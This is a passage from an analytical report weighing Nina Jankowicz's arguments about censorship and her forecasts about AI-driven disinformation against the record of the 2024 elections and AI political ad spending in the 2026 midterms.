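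Foundation for Freedom Online adds that by asking foreign regulators to fine American platforms, Jankowicz is helping them get around the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection of free speech. The worry is reasonable, because a company facing large fines has a motive to delete lawful posts to be safe.

Jankowicz (2026) gives her fullest reply to the charge of censorship in *You're Wrong About Nina Jankowicz*. She writes that the Disinformation Governance Board was meant to advise on the Department of Homeland Security's own speech. If a rumour spread that the southern border was open to all migrants, for example, the department would state its actual position. She says the board never had the power to censor anyone, directly or indirectly, and that every document released since contradicts the charge. The board had no budget, and she was its only full-time employee.

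She also argues that research is protected speech, and that researchers may study public posts and tell platforms or the government what they find. Her main example is the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that critics accused of censoring 22 million tweets about the 2020 election. The group had tracked those tweets but identified only 2,890 as likely violations of Twitter's rules, and Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of the 2,890.

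The board's charter supports her account of its purpose, and her figures refute the claim about 22 million tweets. But those figures imply that Twitter acted on about a thousand posts the researchers had identified. Critics can object to that as pressure on lawful speech, while she can say that the researchers were speaking and a private company decided what to do.

Jankowicz overstates what the courts have decided. She told Congress that the Supreme Court and others had found "no substance" in the censorship claims. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the link between the officials' conduct and their own injury needed to sue. It did not decide whether the government's contacts with platforms were lawful.

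A March 2025 ruling in New York helps her argument more. A federal judge dismissed a left-leaning news site's suit against the government and NewsGuard, holding that NewsGuard's labels for news sites were "a far cry from the threat of adverse government action". The ruling did not decide whether governments should pay for such ratings.

Her reply about the board's lack of power and researchers' right to speak does not address whether a state should fine platforms for "hateful" content, much of which is legal in the United States. Canada, Britain and the European Union allow more limits on speech than American law does. Jankowicz's support for fines puts her closer to their view, while her critics would rather leave more falsehood and abuse online than give officials the power to impose them.

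## How did her assessments compare with what happened in 2024?

Generative AI appeared in many 2024 campaigns, but the most widely spread falsehoods in the United States mostly did not involve it. Jankowicz's July 2024 view that fears about it were "somewhat overblown" therefore holds up well. Her broader claims about domestic politicians and weakened defences are harder to check, because she seldom said what evidence would count against them.

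### The Slovak audio and the Biden robocall

In the Slovak recording of September 2023, a voice like that of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, discusses rigging the election. Jackson and Conroy add that he seemed to threaten to raise the price of beer. His party lost days later, as the Munich Security Conference recounts. The timing doesn't establish that a deepfake decided the election, though some commentators concluded that it had. The last polls had put Progressive Slovakia close to the winner, Smer, which could easily have won without the recording.

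Four months later, New Hampshire voters answered calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Biden still won as a write-in candidate. According to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), a New Orleans street magician made the audio for the calls in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired the magician, $6 million. It also banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felonies, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

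Both fakes were audio, which Jackson and Conroy consider more threatening than video because it is cheaper to make and harder to detect. Jankowicz had thought operatives were less likely to use convincing audio, video or images than text. These two cases are the best evidence against ranking audio below text, although nobody repeated the robocall on a similar scale before November.

### What part AI played in the foreign campaigns

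In late September 2024 the Foreign Malign Influence Center, a US intelligence office, reported that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country. But according to Tuquero, the center also judged that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign operations. Foreign operators still had to bypass the tools' restrictions, avoid detection and reach their target audience.

One of the best-known Russian fakes of the campaign was a staged video in which an actor claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Analysts tied it to Storm-1516, a Russian network that made similar videos to undermine trust in the vote in Pennsylvania and Georgia. The operators published the hit-and-run story on a website posing as a San Francisco news outlet, the kind of disguise Jankowicz had described to PEN America in July.

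AI had a clearer role in Doppelganger, the operation that copies real news sites. The operators had used AI to create some of the social media ads promoting the sites, and the Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's web domains in September. Jackson and Conroy also report that one of the department's September cases involved website copy with chatbot prompts accidentally left in, a mistake Jankowicz had mentioned in July.

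Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, used fake profiles of American voters to post divisive messages. In her December 2025 evidence to Parliament, Jankowicz counts it among China's "conventional disinformation tactics" and treats generative AI as a later addition. She slightly understates AI's role, because OpenAI had reported in May 2024 that people behind Spamouflage were using its models to write posts.

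Of these cases, Tenet Media had the most funding, about $10 million from RT, and needed software least. Russia was paying for an audience that already trusted the speaker, which AI could not produce.

Jackson and Conroy quote a Microsoft report from August 2024 that describes the same preference among operators generally. Nearly all had tried to include AI content, but many had gone back to simple edits, mislabelled footage and false claims under a trusted logo.

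### Counting the fakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked the fears against every entry in WIRED's AI Elections Project, which tracked known political uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

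They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Most people who used AI for campaigning apparently just wanted better material, such as a speech in a language the candidate didn't speak. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. The 39 also include chatbots that gave wrong answers about elections, so some could still have misled people. Four of the remaining cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 known attempts at political deception.

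Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that none of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden call, for example. Their reasoning is persuasive for a single recording or picture, but less so for an operation that needs thousands of different replies, like the network of accounts Linvill and Warren found on X, because a small saving on each reply adds up.

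Cheap fakes were far more common than AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project, an American education non-profit, found seven times as many of them in the known misinformation it documented about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Cheap fakes can take very little skill. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, which made him appear to predict victory for Narendra Modi. These ratios don't account for how many people saw each item, and one widely shared fake can matter more than many obscure ones.

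Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence on why the effects were small. Their main reason is that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. An eight-month campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only a slight effect on turnout.

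If professional campaigns achieve so little, an anonymous fake in a crowded feed will probably achieve less. Simon and Altay conclude that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. But the experiments they cite tested conventional campaigning, so they don't show how well a chatbot persuades someone in a long conversation.

Counts like these include only the cases somebody noticed. Brookings, a Washington research institute, points out that AI content is hard to count because it spreads through many channels, researchers lack access to platforms' data, and wholly generated material is increasingly difficult to identify. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that WIRED's list may have many gaps. The gaps are probably largest for ordinary text, which most concerned Jankowicz.

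But a fake has to reach many people to sway a national election, and reporters and fact-checkers tend to notice what many people see. The German Marshall Fund's separate list, which began in September 2023, has only 133 entries. Researchers are therefore unlikely to have missed a fake video with a mass audience. They could much more easily have missed machine-written comments in small online groups.

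The counts also can't measure slow damage to trust. Jackson and Conroy compared the risk to "a cancer" rather than a heart attack, and one participant in their research worried that people would stop trying to work out what is true. Simon and Altay reply that alarm about AI may reduce trust in elections. Both claims could be true, but Americans' trust in politicians and the media was already low before ChatGPT, and nobody has separated AI's effect from other causes.

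### Claim by claim

The table sets Jankowicz's main claims against the 2024 record.

| Claim | When she made it | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI mainly enlarges old tactics | Inferred from remarks in 2024–26 | Supported |
| Operatives will use machine-written text more than convincing fakes | July 2024 | Partly supported, but covert text is hard to count |
| Anyone with an explosive deepfake will save it for the last days | July 2024 | Unsupported, as no such deepfake appeared in the US |
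| Politicians dismiss real evidence as AI-made | October 2024 | Supported as a practice; benefit to them unproven |
| Domestic politicians are a major and growing source of disinformation | February 2024 | Major role supported; growth unmeasured |
| Weakened defences made the country easier to manipulate | February 2024 | Weakening supported in part; effect untestable |
| A flood of disinformation is coming | February 2024, in an essay's title | Untestable |

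Jankowicz's forecast about text weighed fluent writing against convincing fakes and largely overlooked pictures that could be effective without fooling anyone. Many of the AI pictures that spread in 2024 were jokes and exaggerations of this kind. The ones about Haitian immigrants that worried Tiffany Hsu followed a false claim by Donald Trump and JD Vance that immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. Satire was also the most common purpose of the political deepfakes in a database by Purdue University researchers, followed by harming someone's reputation.

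Jankowicz's warning about timing was closer to right than the table suggests. Russian operators released damaging material late, as she had feared, though they made it with people and props. PolitiFact was debunking their staged Pennsylvania and Georgia videos in the last two weeks before the vote. However, Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, told Tuquero that there was no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places.

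Jankowicz was accurate about the liar's dividend, but she was describing cases that had already happened, not predicting them. Trump had also used the tactic before his claim about the rally crowds, when he falsely called a montage of his own gaffes AI-generated. It is less clear whether such denials work. Mark Robinson, who blamed AI for the posts reported under his name, lost the North Carolina governor's race by almost 15 points. He was already behind when the story broke, and his defeat doesn't show how many people believed him.

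Better evidence supports her emphasis on domestic politicians. Trump repeatedly said that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, although cases of noncitizens voting are extremely rare. In a poll that October, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizen voting. The poll doesn't show how many of them got the worry from Trump, but he spread the claim through speeches and interviews, without needing a bot network or an image generator. An American consultant was also behind the robocall. According to another Brookings article, from the summer of 2024, where AI had played a role in that year's elections, either it made up a small share of debunked content or its main users were parties and candidates. To support her statement that domestic use had "ballooned", Jankowicz would need a count from earlier years, which the published passages of her essay don't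 include.

Her claim about defences is only partly right for 2024. Disinformation researchers were under legal and political attack, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading centre for this work, was being dismantled by June. Yet federal agencies publicly exposed several Russian operations before the vote. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, one of the offices whose later dismantling Jankowicz deplores, was still issuing public assessments that autumn. Meta and OpenAI also said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to make images of the candidates, although PolitiFact easily got Meta's tool to produce pictures that fitted the pet-eating story.

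Schiff thinks that such precautions, along with state laws and public warnings, helped to limit the harm. If so, the worst forecasts failed partly because people acted on them. Nobody can say how large a part this played, because the election cannot be rerun without the precautions. Jankowicz's claim that the country was "riper for manipulation than ever" cannot be tested either, because there is no agreed measure for it.

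The passages from her February essay in Political Wire are about politics, and the "flood" in its title is not a forecast about AI. In an article about generative AI, the AI expert Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2023) to expect "a tsunami of misinformation", though he added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. In July, Jankowicz was much more cautious than Etzioni had been.

She has said little about how her own forecasts turned out. Her Hamburg remark about "old school" misinformation comes closest to a retrospective judgment. She also discussed the subject in PBS's *AI, Deepfakes, and Misinformation with American Sunlight Project* (2025), but the programme's published summary does not include her view of the 2024 result.

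### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns have since taken up AI openly. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was so small. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024.

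The Wesleyan Media Project finds these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in the ads it already tracks. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) warns that the total is an undercount. The project had identified at least 164 ads by early September, backed by just under $80 million. By 11 October it had identified 220, backed by $137 million. More than 70% of those videos did not disclose the use of AI.

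The $187 million total can include ads that used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake, so it doesn't measure deception. But some ads were plainly deceptive. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran one in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender.

The 2024 finding that AI was marginal no longer holds for American political advertising. The growth fits Jankowicz's emphasis on domestic politicians, but not an expectation that text would matter more than video. She had been talking about covert operatives, who need to avoid notice, whereas campaigns want their ads to be seen. The finding that AI had little effect on votes may still hold, because spending measures only how much campaigns used it. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg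 that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI-made. He also worries that some voters will stop believing anything. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford similarly says that AI is worsening an existing loss of faith in institutions.

No comment from Jankowicz on the $187 million or the Paxton ad could easily be found, although she discussed the midterms with The Steady State that November.
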